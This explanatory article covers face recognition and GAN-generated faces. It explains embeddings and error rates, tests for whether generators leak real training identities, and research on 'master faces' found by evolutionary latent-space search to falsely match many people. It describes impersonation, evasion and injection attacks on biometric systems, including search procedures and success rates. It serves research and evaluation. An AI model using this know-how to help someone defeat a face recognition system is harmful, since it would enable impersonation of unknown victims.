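# GAN-Generated Faces and Face Recognition: Attack, Evasion and the Limits of Identifying Real People

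## How do face recognition systems and face generators work?

Face recognition systems automatically compare faces to establish who someone is. Phones use them to unlock, airports use them to check travellers against their documents, and police forces use them to search collections of mugshots. A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of a face, usually one that belongs to no real person. From 2018 the best-known generators were generative adversarial networks (GANs), especially StyleGAN. Researchers soon applied these generators to face recognition, to make pictures that pass as a real person or hide a real person's identity, and to supply test faces without photographing anyone. A generator has no information about a real person's identity unless it was given some, so when judging this work it helps to ask where that information came from.

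### From a photograph to a match

Kim, Jain and Liu (2025), in *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, divide the process into enrolment and recognition. At enrolment, the system reduces a photograph of a known person to a compact numerical summary and stores it as a template. At recognition, it reduces a new photograph in the same way and compares the result with what it has stored. The recogniser is the model that produces and compares these summaries. A face recognition system consists of the recogniser, a camera, checks and a database.

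ArcFace, a well-known design, shows the steps. Software first finds the face and locates five points on it (the eyes, the tip of the nose and the corners of the mouth). It then rotates and scales the picture so that these points fall in standard places, and cuts out a square of 112 by 112 pixels. A deep neural network converts the square into 512 numbers, the embedding. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, scale every embedding to the same length, which places all faces on the surface of a sphere in 512 dimensions and leaves only the direction to carry information. To compare embeddings *a* and *b*, the recogniser takes the cosine of the angle between them:

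cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If it reaches a chosen threshold, the system classifies the two faces as the same person.

Training teaches the network to map photographs of the same person to similar directions. One of the training sets Deng and colleagues used holds 5.8 million images of 85,000 people. Each person gets a reference direction, and training moves the embedding of each photograph towards its own person's direction and away from the others. Before scoring a photograph, their method, ArcFace, adds 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to its angle from the correct direction, so a photograph only slightly closer to the correct direction than to another still counts as an error. In their training run, the typical angle to the correct direction fell from about 90 degrees to about 30. After training,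 they discard the reference directions and keep the network, which can embed any face, including those of people who were not in the training set.

It is hard to say exactly what the 512 numbers record. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one summary, so nobody can easily tell which features produced a given match. The similarity score is also uninformative without its error rate, because recognisers can use very different scales. In *Face Recognition*, a talk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother (2026) compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One recent commercial recogniser returned a score of 6803.72 and another returned 0.4118. Both were strong matches, at a level that fewer than one pair of strangers in two million would reach.

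### Thresholds, errors and the luck of a stranger

Systems use these comparisons for verification or identification. Verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone checks that the person unlocking it is its owner. Identification searches for a face among many enrolled people, as when a camera checks passers-by against a watchlist.

Either can make two kinds of error. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the recogniser wrongly accepts at a given threshold, and the false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons between two pictures of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR. Grother describes the threshold as an instrument of policy set by the system's owner, and it will differ between a bank and a photo album. NIST's verification test uses a default FMR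 of one in a million. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, a recogniser that placed 112th out of more than 350 on border photographs had an FNMR of 0.0108 at that setting, which means it wrongly rejected about one genuine pair in 93.

The FMR also sets the baseline that any impersonation has to beat. At an FMR of 0.1%, a random stranger who claims to be someone else passes one verification in 1,000, with no technical skill whatever. Searches multiply the chances. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the probability that a search of *N* enrolled people produces at least one false match, if the comparisons are independent, as

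1 − (1 − FMR)^N

While the result stays small, it is close to *N* times the FMR.

| FMR | People compared | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |

The third row is Grother's example of a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats. One visitor in 2,000 matches somebody on the list by chance, so the casino can expect five false alarms for every 10,000 visitors. The last row matters more for generated faces. On these assumptions, a picture of a person who does not exist will more likely than not match somebody when searched against a million real people at an FMR of one in a million.

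The formula does not fit every search algorithm. NIST cautions that a significant minority do not work as a series of independent comparisons, and some hold the rate of false alarms roughly constant as the database grows. The FMR also varies with sex, age and origin. Grother shows results for a 2023 recogniser at a threshold with a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000. Two Polish men aged 20 to 35 falsely matched in about one in 16,000 comparisons, two Kenyan women aged 20 or under in about one in 200, and two Nigerian women over 65 in about one in 72. An attack's success rate should therefore be compared with the FMR for strangers of the target's own sex, age and origin, because some of its apparent success may be ordinary resemblance. Image quality matters too. In Grother's examples, tiny pictures of 32 by 24 pixels gave high scores between different people. Error rates measured on good photographs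 may not apply to odd images, and generated images can be odd in ways that are hard to see.

Some searches use no threshold. In what Grother calls investigation mode, the system returns a fixed number of candidates, ranked from best to worst, even if all their scores are poor, and a human reviewer makes the decision. Such a search returns real people's names for any face, including an invented one.

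### How a GAN learns to make faces

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues at the Université de Montréal introduced GANs in 2014. A GAN consists of two neural networks in competition. The generator turns a latent code, a list of random numbers *z*, into an image *G(z)*. The discriminator receives generated images mixed with real photographs and gives each a score *D* between 0 for fake and 1 for real. Training alternates between them. One step adjusts the discriminator so that its scores for photographs move towards 1 and its scores for generated images towards 0, and the next adjusts the generator so that *D(G(z))* moves towards 1. In the original formulation both act on a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the generator's updates lower:

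E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here *x* is a real photograph and E stands for an average. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) compares the generator to a counterfeiter and the discriminator to the police. As the police get better at spotting fake notes, the counterfeiter has to make more convincing ones to get them through.

During training, the generator learns about faces only through corrections passed back through the discriminator, and never receives a photograph itself. The finished generator models how faces vary across the training set. Because the basic method uses no names, the generator has no index for retrieving a particular person.

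### StyleGAN and its latent spaces

*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which was trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 face photographs of 1024 by 1024 pixels. The researchers' employer, the chip company NVIDIA, collected the photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and released them with a notice against using them to develop facial recognition. The photographs take up 89 gigabytes, while the generator's 26.2 million adjustable parameters take up about 105 megabytes at four bytes each. The generator therefore cannot be storing the whole collection, though the difference in size does not rule out that it retains traces of a few faces.

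A StyleGAN picture starts as *z*, 512 numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution. A small eight-layer mapping network converts *z* into another list of 512 numbers, *w*, to help separate properties of the face that are entangled in *z*. If the training set contains no long-haired men, for example, the space of *z* has to bend around the missing combination because every *z* must yield a plausible face. This entangles hair length with sex. The space of *w*, called W, need not follow any fixed distribution, and Karras and colleagues argue that training therefore straightens it. Moving in one direction in W then tends to change one property of the face.

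The picture itself takes shape in a second network of 18 layers, two for each resolution from 4 by 4 pixels up to 1024 by 1024. This network always starts from the same learned constant, and the generator copies *w* to all 18 layers to make one face differ from another. At each layer a learned transformation turns *w* into a "style", a pair of numbers for every feature map (one of the many intermediate images inside the network). The layer rescales each map *x* to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, then applies its pair:

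new x = scale × (x − mean) / standard deviation + shift

Random noise, added after each layer's main computation, settles such matters as where single hairs fall, and leaves identity and pose as they were.

Karras and colleagues showed what the layers control by feeding them codes from two different faces. Styles copied from one face into the coarsest layers, up to 8 by 8 pixels, brought along its pose, general face shape and glasses. The middle layers, at 16 and 32 pixels, carried smaller facial features and the hair style, while the finest mainly carried colour. They also used a "truncation trick", which pulls a code part of the way towards the average code before generating the picture:

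w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

At ψ = 0.7, a value used for illustrations, the faces are more reliably realistic but less varied. At ψ = 0, every code would give the same average face.

The design allows the 18 copies of *w* to differ, which gives each image 18 × 512 = 9,216 adjustable numbers instead of 512. *Image2StyleGAN* (2019) called this extended space W+, and *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) calls it W^k, where *k* is the number of style inputs. Abdal, Qin and Wonka used the space in *Image2StyleGAN* to reproduce existing photographs, adjusting a code step by step until the generated image resembled the photograph. The results were poor when they searched in W, but in W+ they reproduced a photograph of Barack Obama faithfully, with slight smoothing.

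Abdal and colleagues also reproduced images of cats, dogs, paintings and cars with a generator trained only on human faces. In one comparison, the code for a face ended about 31 units from that of the average face, while the codes for the other images ended between 71 and 104 units away. They conjecture that the early layers still produce something like a face and the later ones cover it. Finding a code in W+ for a real person's portrait is therefore not evidence that the generator had learnt that person, because the likeness, like that of the car, came from the photograph used to guide the search.

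Diffusion models have since taken over much of this work. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, without a discriminator, and generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing it over many steps, often guided by a text prompt. According to *Evidence-based Decision Modeling for Synthetic Face Detection with Uncertainty-driven Active Learning* (2026), diffusion models train more stably and cover the variety of the training data better, while GANs are faster but remain prone to "mode collapse", in which the output shrinks to a narrow range. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Real Faces*, reviewed 25 sets of synthetic faces made for face recognition and found a clear shift from GANs to diffusion. The shift is incomplete, since three of the GAN-based sets they list date from 2025 conferences. Diffusion models also provide more ways for a person's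 identity to enter the generated images. DreamBooth, for instance, adapts a trained model to a specific person using a few reference pictures.

### Kinds of attack

A recogniser measures how similar faces are and does not test whether the person exists. It converts a StyleGAN face into 512 numbers, just as it would a photograph of a real person, and the result may or may not be close to a real person's template. The field treats detecting fakes as separate work. Kim and colleagues leave it out of their history of face recognition, and NIST has one programme for testing "who is in an image" and another for questions such as whether the image is a morph (one face made from two people). A recogniser can therefore accept a generated face that another part of the same system rejects.

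Attacks can aim at impersonation or evasion. Impersonation means being accepted as someone else, which requires a score above the threshold against that person's template. Evasion means not being recognised as oneself, which requires a score below the threshold against one's own template. An impersonation attack has to succeed more often than a stranger would by chance. An evasion attack has to succeed more often than the system's ordinary false non-match rate (FNMR), and it also has to work better than simply looking away from the camera.

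The attacker's access matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker can use the recogniser's internals to calculate how each small change to an image or latent code would move the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the recogniser's answers, or nothing. An attacker who sees nothing can still optimise an image on another recogniser and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. This hope is reasonable because recognisers are trained on similar photographs for similar purposes, but confirming it requires a test on a recogniser that was not used in the optimisation.

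Attacks also differ in how the false image reaches the recogniser. In a digital attack, the simplest kind to stage in a laboratory, the researcher gives the recogniser an image file. A presentation attack puts a false face, such as a print, a screen or a mask, in front of the camera, and the printing, lighting and lens all alter the image the recogniser receives. An injection attack replaces the camera's output with false images, which avoids those alterations but requires control of the device or the connection. False images can also enter at enrolment. Grother notes that some passport offices accept photographs that applicants supply themselves. Systems in use often add liveness checks, which look for signs of a living person in front of the camera, but tests that feed image files to a recogniser alone don't include these checks.

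## Do generated faces match real people by accident?

The website This Person Does Not Exist shows a new GAN-made face each time a visitor reloads the page. Its name can mean that no real person looks like the face, which is probably false when a recogniser searches enough people. It can also mean that the generator did not take the face from a real person, which would be false if people from the generator's training or conditioning data reappeared in its pictures. Researchers call this reappearance identity leakage.

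A high similarity score could result from chance resemblance or from leakage. Chance resemblance should produce matches equally often for people inside and outside the training set, while leakage produces them only for people whose photographs were in it. A sound test therefore needs a comparison group of real people outside the training set, or a good substitute for one, and most of the early studies had neither.

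### The first tests of StyleGAN2

In *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!* (2021), Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn tested StyleGAN2, StyleGAN's successor, which NVIDIA also trained on FFHQ. They generated 70,000 faces, ran them and the 70,000 FFHQ photographs through five face recognisers, and dropped every image that any of the five failed to process, leaving 69,372 generated faces and 57,094 real ones. They then paired the real photographs with one another (28,547 pairs) and each real photograph with one generated face (57,094 pairs). If the generated faces carried traces of the people in FFHQ, the mixed pairs should score as more similar than the real pairs.

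Generated faces did match real people by accident with two recognisers, ArcFace and SphereFace. FaceNet and the open-source package face_recognition showed a slight shift the other way, and the commercial MegaMatcher showed no difference. Accuracy does not explain these differences, because on a separate set of 333 people MegaMatcher was the most accurate of the five and ArcFace came second, but SphereFace was near the bottom.

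The most striking result came from ArcFace, which matched the mixed pairs 6.6 times as often as the real pairs at a threshold that accepted one real pair in 1,000. Tinsley and colleagues concluded that people in the training set were 6.6 times as likely to be falsely matched as people outside it. But all the real people in both sets of pairs came from FFHQ, so the experiment included nobody from outside the training set. It cannot distinguish leakage from a tendency of generated faces to resemble everybody a little more than real faces do.

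Tinsley and colleagues used a truncation of ψ = 0.5, which pulls every face halfway to the average one. In *Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective*, Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei (2022) found that truncation also changes the racial mix of the faces. Their automatic classifier labelled 58% of FFHQ faces as white, but 78% of StyleGAN2 faces at ψ = 0.5. On those figures, replacing one real face in each pair with a generated one raises the share of pairs with two white-labelled faces from about 33% to about 45%. Strangers of the same origin falsely match more often, so part of the factor of 6.6 may come from this change in the mix.

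Pries and colleagues concluded that StyleGAN2 generates new people. They mixed the FFHQ photographs with 100,000 generated faces, embedded them all, and clustered images that lay close together, so that each cluster stood for one person. They then measured how far each cluster consisted of only real or only generated images, and compared this with random shuffling. Four recognisers and two truncation settings gave eight clusterings, and in seven of them real and generated faces were separated much more than chance would predict.

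This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a few hundred copied faces among 170,000 images would hardly change an average of this kind. Most images also belonged to no cluster, since no clustering produced more than 5,592 clusters. A recogniser may separate generated faces from photographs for reasons unrelated to identity. Pries and colleagues note that their recognisers were trained only on real photographs, and that adding generated faces to the training data might allow a better comparison.

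### Many photographs of few people

FFHQ mostly contains one portrait per person. In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) studied GANs trained on many photographs of each person and devised an identity membership attack. The attacker tries to determine whether a certain person was in the training set, using photographs of that person that were not used in training.

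In the main experiment, the attacker had 8,631 suspects from a public set of celebrity photographs called VGGFace2. Webster and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them, using photographs that were not in the GAN's training data. They then generated two faces per suspect, about 17,000 in total, and the classifier matched each face to the suspect it most resembled. If the faces were spread evenly, each suspect would be matched to about two. The stricter version of the attack flagged anyone matched to more than 20.

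The following results are for StyleGAN. Webster and colleagues used between 330 and 370 photographs per person throughout, and varied the number of people.

| People in the training set | Flagged people who were in it | Training people found | Correct by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24.6% | 56.7% | 0.35% |
| 111 | 69.5% | 36.9% | 1.3% |
| 220 | 75.5% | 16.8% | 2.6% |
| 440 | 42.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
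| 880 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 10.2% |

With 111 people, the percentages work out to 59 flagged suspects, 41 of whom had been in the training set. With 880 people, they work out to 21 flagged suspects, three of them correct, which is little better than guessing.

A large training set does not protect people who have far more photographs in it than others, however. In another experiment, the training set had 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack flagged 32 suspects, and 18 of them were among the 80, whereas guessing would have been right less than 1% of the time.

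Generated faces can match real people because GAN training rewards matching the variety of the training set. A generator that perfectly matched a set showing 30 people would draw only those 30, in new poses and lighting. In a larger set, someone with 300 photographs makes up a noticeable part of the variety, so the generator gains by learning that face from many angles. A single portrait among 70,000 contributes almost nothing, so the generator does better by learning what faces have in common. Long training can make the problem worse. In one of Webster and colleagues' tests, the attack's precision kept rising after the pictures had stopped improving. They also warn that FFHQ may contain some people many times over, because its makers took no specific precaution against repeats.

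Webster and colleagues' attack can confirm a suspicion that a known person appears in a GAN's training data, but it cannot identify an unknown person. They tested it on GANs they had trained themselves on chosen celebrities, and the attacker had to start with photographs of the suspects. These results support a narrower claim than MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces*, which presented the work as a challenge to the idea behind This Person Does Not Exist. Webster told the magazine that people could also use the attack to check whether somebody had trained a generator on their pictures without consent.

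### Why almost every generated face finds a match

Researchers have since built large sets of generated faces for training recognisers, with several images of each invented person. These sets are meant to protect real people's privacy, which they fail to do if they reproduce faces from the generator's training photographs. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, examined six such sets, two made with GANs, three with diffusion models and one with both. For each set they compared every generated image with every photograph used to train its generator, ranked the pairs by similarity, and inspected the top 1,500 by eye. In all six they found pairs that several observers unanimously judged to show the same person.

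They also found that almost every generated image had at least one training photograph above the recogniser's threshold, set at a false match rate of one in 10,000. Chance alone would produce this. One of the training sets, CASIA-WebFace, holds 494,414 photographs of 10,575 film and television people. At one false match in 10,000 comparisons, a stranger's face would match about 49 of those photographs. Even FFHQ, with 70,000 photographs, would yield about seven matches.

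Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel therefore did not infer leakage from scores alone. Some of their top pairs showed young children, whom both recognisers and human observers find hard to tell apart. Some of the generated images contained no face, and other pairs did not look like the same person. Their evidence for leakage is the pairs that remained after inspection, which show that leakage happens but not how often.

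In their 2025 review, *Beyond Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found similar false alarms when they used a single recogniser to compare synthetic datasets with CASIA-WebFace. The same photograph of a person in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven synthetic datasets.

Many of the same researchers then tested the method itself in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026). They compared nine synthetic sets with four collections of real photographs (CASIA-WebFace, FFHQ, and the celebrity collections CelebA and WebFace4M). They used five recognisers, each with its threshold set to give an FMR of one in 1,000 on pairs of different people from a standard test set, Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW). For every generated image, they found the most similar real photograph and counted how often the similarity score passed the threshold.

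The outcome depended heavily on the recogniser. The same images from HyperFace, a GAN-based set, scored 0.3% against the same CelebA photographs with IResNet18, 57.4% with TransFace and 97.4% with EdgeFace.

The method also found leakage where there could hardly be any. All nine sets scored 100%, or very nearly, against CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, whether or not their generators had used those photographs. SynMulti-PIE, for example, came from a StyleGAN2 trained only on FFHQ, yet it scored 100% against both. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call this phantom leakage. They also used EdgeFace to compare the real people in CASIA-WebFace with one another. The closest pairs of real strangers were more alike than the closest pairs of a real photograph and a face from CemiFace, one of the synthetic sets, so the old method would also find leakage between real people.

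The size of the search explains much of this. WebFace4M has 4.2 million photographs, so a false match rate (FMR) of one in 1,000 implies about 4,200 chance matches per generated face. At the same rate, each face should have about 70 matches in FFHQ, but IResNet18 found a match there for only 1.2% of CemiFace's images. An FMR measured on LFW evidently does not apply to every other collection, which is another reason to distrust a fixed threshold.

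Some phantom leakage may be real leakage, because different collections of web photographs often show the same celebrities. By the annotators' count in *Identity Overlap Between Face Recognition Train/Test Data* (2024), 47% of the people in LFW also appear in MS1MV2, one of ArcFace's training sets. A generator trained on one collection could therefore reproduce someone who is also in another. This might explain a few very close matches, but not a match for every image.

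### Scaled Overlap

Borsukiewicz and colleagues replaced the threshold with a comparison, adapting a test that Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020) had designed for generators of any kind in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*. The researcher keeps some real examples out of the training set, then measures how far each held-out example and each generated example lies from its nearest training example. If the generator has learnt without copying, the probability that a generated example lies closer to the training set than a held-out one is one half. If generated examples are closer more often than that, the generator is copying.

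The makers of published face generators have usually trained them on every photograph they had, so there are no held-out people. Borsukiewicz and colleagues let the real photographs supply the comparison instead. For each real photograph they find the most similar photograph of a *different* person in the same collection, and record the score. For each generated face they find the most similar real photograph and record that score too. All scores are averages over the five recognisers. Scaled Overlap (SO) compares the two lists:

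SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

f_S(x) is the distribution of the generated faces' scores, and F_R(x) is the share of real photographs whose nearest-stranger score is no higher than x. The integral averages F_R(x) over the generated faces' scores, so SO is the probability, in per cent, that a randomly chosen generated face is closer to its nearest real photograph than a randomly chosen real photograph is to its nearest stranger.

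The reference point is 50 because, if the two lists have the same distribution, each draw is equally likely to be the higher one. In that case f_S is the derivative of F_R, and the integral of F_R times its derivative is ½F_R², which rises from 0 to ½ as F_R goes from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that no generated face comes as close to a real person as real strangers come to each other, and 100 means that all of them come closer.

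Suppose a collection has only four real photographs, with nearest-stranger scores of 0.30, 0.36, 0.42 and 0.48, and a generator has produced four faces.

| Generated face | Similarity to its nearest real photograph | Real photographs it beats |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 25% |
| B | 0.39 | 50% |
| C | 0.45 | 75% |
| D | 0.55 | 100% |

SO is the average of the last column, which is 62.5. These generated faces are somewhat closer to the real people than the real people are to each other.

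The measure can also be applied to identities. Borsukiewicz and colleagues average the embeddings of all pictures of each invented person and each real person, then compare the invented people's averages with the real people's. Averaging should cancel much of what differs between pictures of the same person, such as pose and lighting, and leave what they have in common.

### Which sets leak

Three of the 36 comparisons between a synthetic set and a real collection gave an identity-level score above 50. In all three, the generator had used the real collection in some way. The table lists these three scores with some of the lower ones.

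| Synthetic set | Generator | Real collection | Used by the generator? | SO, images | SO, identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | Diffusion | WebFace4M | Yes, for conditioning | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | GAN | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | GAN | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | Diffusion | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| SynFace | GAN | FFHQ | Yes | 18.9 | 33.3 |
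| SynMulti-PIE | GAN | FFHQ | Yes | 13.3 | 22.0 |
| IDNet | GAN | FFHQ | No | 4.4 | 10.8 |
| SFace2 | GAN | FFHQ | No | 4.1 | 9.6 |

CemiFace's diffusion model was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the generated set scores only 44.4 against that dataset. The leak is instead from WebFace4M, which is associated with the recogniser that supplied the model's identity information. Borsukiewicz and colleagues examined the closest pairs and found that five of the 55 pictures of each synthetic person were copies of a real photograph. Without those five, the image-level score fell to 49, which is about chance, but the identity-level score was still 89. The remaining pictures do not copy any photograph, but together they portray someone very close to a real person.

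SFace2 and IDNet are the clearest GAN cases. Each comes from a version of StyleGAN2 trained on CASIA-WebFace with every real person as a labelled class, whereas a standard StyleGAN has no identity labels. The generator also had many photographs of each person, 47 on average, which fits what Webster and colleagues had found about repeated photographs. However, IDNet's score of 57.1 is only modestly higher than the 47.6 that IDiff-Face scores against a collection it never used.

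SynFace and SynMulti-PIE, the GAN sets trained on FFHQ alone, are the most comparable here to the faces on This Person Does Not Exist. At 33.3 and 22.0, they are less similar to the people in FFHQ than those people are to one another. They are still more similar to FFHQ than IDNet and SFace2 are, so training on a collection does make generated faces more like the people in it. Two things may also lower their scores. FFHQ has no identity labels, so Borsukiewicz and colleagues had to treat each photograph as a different person, and anyone who appears twice makes real "strangers" look more alike than they are. Generated faces also differ from photographs in general ways that lower all their similarity scores.

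A score below 50 does not rule out leakage. Borsukiewicz and colleagues mixed real photographs into HyperFace and found that the score rose linearly with their share. Before any were added, HyperFace scored 14.7 against WebFace4M at the image level. Even if every leaked image scored the full 100, about 41% of the set would have to be leaked for the overall score to reach 50.

Testing against people who really were held out of training avoids some of these difficulties. *FaceKit* (2026), a toolkit for studying the facial features of rare diseases, reports such a test for a StyleGAN3 generator trained on photographs of patients and intended for release. The test used a second generator, trained in the same way on 3,602 photographs of 2,547 patients, with 957 photographs of 661 other patients held out. The match threshold was set so that 1% of the held-out photographs matched a training photograph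 of someone with the same disease. At that threshold, only 0.17% of the generated faces matched one with ArcFace, and two other recognisers gave similar figures. The generated pictures resembled the training photographs more than the held-out ones did in texture, pose and lighting, but the measure used for this comparison barely distinguished one patient from another.

This agrees with the earlier work, since the training set had thousands of patients and fewer than two photographs of each. The result is least certain for the rarest diseases, with 13 to 19 patients in training, where *FaceKit* could not rule out an effect.

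Synthetic faces can carry weak traces of the real collection behind them, even where no individual is recognisable. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic set, and tried to identify the real collection behind each set from the embeddings. They were right in six of the 11 cases, whereas guessing at random among their seven candidates would have been right in about two. But every generator had used FFHQ, CASIA-WebFace or both, and someone who knew this could have expected six correct answers by choosing between those two at random.

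### What the scores say about one picture

Scaled Overlap (SO) is an average, so a low score can hide a generated face that copies a real person. Suppose the four generated faces in the example had scored 0.31, 0.33, 0.35 and 0.98. The first three each score higher than a quarter of the real photographs and the last scores higher than all of them, so SO is 43.75. This is below 50, although one of the generated pictures almost certainly shows a real person. A high SO is also inconclusive about any single picture. CemiFace's 93.3, for example, describes a tendency across thousands of invented people.

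Most generated faces do not seem to come from any one person. For each generated image, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found the ten most similar real photographs, which most often showed six to eight different people. A single person dominated the ten photographs for 6.6% of SFace2's images and 5.6% of IDNet's when these were compared with CASIA-WebFace, and for fewer than 5% of images in most other sets.

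To judge a single picture, Borsukiewicz and colleagues still recommend the older approach of finding the closest real photographs and inspecting them by eye, but with several recognisers doing the search instead of one. This requires access to the training photographs, which the makers of many recent diffusion models have not disclosed. Without them, someone who finds a real person resembling a generated face cannot tell whether the generator learnt that face or produced it by chance.

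## Can one generated face match many people?

The matches described so far happened by accident. An attacker could instead search for a picture that matches as many people as possible, then try it on a stranger's account without knowing what the stranger looks like. Researchers call such a picture a master face, by analogy with a master key. From 2020, two research groups made master faces with StyleGAN, and one reported that a single picture could match a fifth of the people in a test set. Tests on newer recognisers have found much lower match rates, though some were still several times higher than the rate for a random stranger's face.

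### From wolves to master prints

*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum et al., 2022) traces the idea to a 1998 study of speaker recognition, which grouped people by the errors they cause and named each group after an animal. Sheep match themselves well and others poorly, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating lambs. Biometrics researchers later used "wolf" for any sample, natural or artificial, that a system falsely accepts as many different people.

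The first "master" samples were fingerprints. Phone sensors are small and often read only part of a finger, and partial prints are easier to confuse than whole ones. In 2017 Roy, Memon and Ross described MasterPrints, partial fingerprints that match many people. Bontrager and colleagues then used a GAN and a search method they called latent variable evolution to produce realistic pictures of such prints. In *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020), Nguyen, Yamagishi and colleagues applied the method to faces by replacing the fingerprint generator with StyleGAN.

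### Why crowded regions matter

The attacker needs a recogniser *M*, a generator *G* and photographs *x* of *n* different people. For a latent code *z*, the quantity to maximise is the share of those people whom the generated face matches at the threshold τ:

coverage(z) = (number of people with cos(M(G(z)), M(x)) ≥ τ) / n

The false match rate (FMR) is the average coverage of real people's photographs, where coverage is the share of other people a photograph matches. A master face is designed to have the highest coverage possible. If embeddings were spread evenly over the sphere, every point would have the same share of people within the threshold, so no search could find a face that matched more people than average.

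Real embeddings are far from evenly spread. For the recognisers that Terhörst and colleagues tested, an FMR of one in 1,000 corresponds to a straight-line distance of 1.18 between embeddings, or a cosine of about 0.30. If embeddings were spread evenly over a sphere in 512 dimensions, those of two strangers would be that close only about once in a trillion comparisons. People's embeddings therefore occupy a small part of the space, which may itself be more crowded in some places than in others. A picture whose embedding falls in a crowded place matches everyone whose embedding is within the matching distance.

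Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, looked for these regions by flattening the embeddings into two-dimensional maps. Their searches tended to end in a dense area near the edge of a cluster, where a face could match people of different ages and both sexes. Their eight main master faces were all male: four elderly men, two middle-aged men and two boys. The photographs used in the searches showed far more men than women, and searches using only photographs of women produced female master faces. The recognisers' training sets contained few children or old people, so the recognisers had probably learnt to separate those groups less well.

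Terhörst and colleagues object that people who cluster in this way may already match one another. On this view, a master face exploits confusions that a particular recogniser makes, and a recogniser trained differently may not make the same ones.

### Searching the latent space

The number of matches changes in whole steps as a picture changes, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. An evolutionary algorithm can still search, because it needs only a score for each attempt. It draws a batch of latent codes at random, the generator turns them into faces, and the recogniser compares each face with the collection of photographs. The algorithm then draws the next batch from near the codes that scored best, and repeats.

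Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried 22 faces in each of 1,000 rounds, and the whole search took less than a day on an ordinary PC without a graphics processor. They scored each face by its average similarity to the photographs, because a count of matches can't rank the faces in a batch when they all score zero. Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf (2021), in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution*, counted matches instead and trained a small neural network during the search to predict which codes were worth trying.

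Neither search requires a photograph of the eventual victim. Both use photographs of other people and the recogniser's scores to find where embeddings are crowded. The resulting face represents a region of the embedding space and contains no information specific to anyone in it, unlike a face made to match one chosen person.

### The early results

Nguyen and colleagues searched for master faces using photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW) or from MOBIO, a set recorded on mobile devices. Their main recogniser was a network trained on CASIA-WebFace. The best face from the LFW search matched about 35% of the LFW people not used in the search, but only on the recogniser that had guided it. They also used a loose threshold, the equal error rate, where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. Their 2021 study reports an ordinary false match rate of 2.3% to 3.3% for this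 recogniser on LFW, so the master face matched about ten times as many people as a stranger's face would.

The generated faces mostly failed on recognisers other than the one used in the search. The 2020 study tested two searches on four recognisers and two datasets, and counted four successes in the 16 combinations. Three were on the recogniser used in the search, and the fourth was on one trained partly on the same photographs. The 2021 study used more recognisers and datasets, and counted any rise above the ordinary false match rate as a success. For faces made with one recogniser and one dataset, it reports 16 successes in 36 tests on recognisers with the same architecture and training data, and three in 72 where both differed.

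One of its apparent successes was against ArcFace, a more modern design. A master face made with another recogniser matched 26% of the people in one LFW group. But at the threshold used, ArcFace also accepted 12% of ordinary strangers in that group, an error rate no bank or border control would tolerate.

Shmelkin and colleagues used stricter thresholds and reported the best-known figures. They took one photograph of each of the 5,749 people in LFW, using 4,038 people for the search and 1,711 for testing. They ran separate searches on three recognisers, setting the FMR to about one in 1,000 for FaceNet and SphereFace and using the recommended threshold for the open-source Dlib. The best face from their method matched 21.6% of the unseen people with Dlib, 17.6% with SphereFace and 16.6% with FaceNet. The rates were only slightly higher for the people used in the search, so the faces had not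 merely been fitted to particular individuals, although each had been fitted to the recogniser that tested it.

Shmelkin and colleagues also tested these recognisers with a random search, in which they drew latent codes at random for the same number of attempts and kept the best. The resulting face matched 4.7% to 9.9% of the unseen people. Such high rates from a random search suggest very crowded regions, although thresholds set on real photographs may also have been too lenient for StyleGAN faces.

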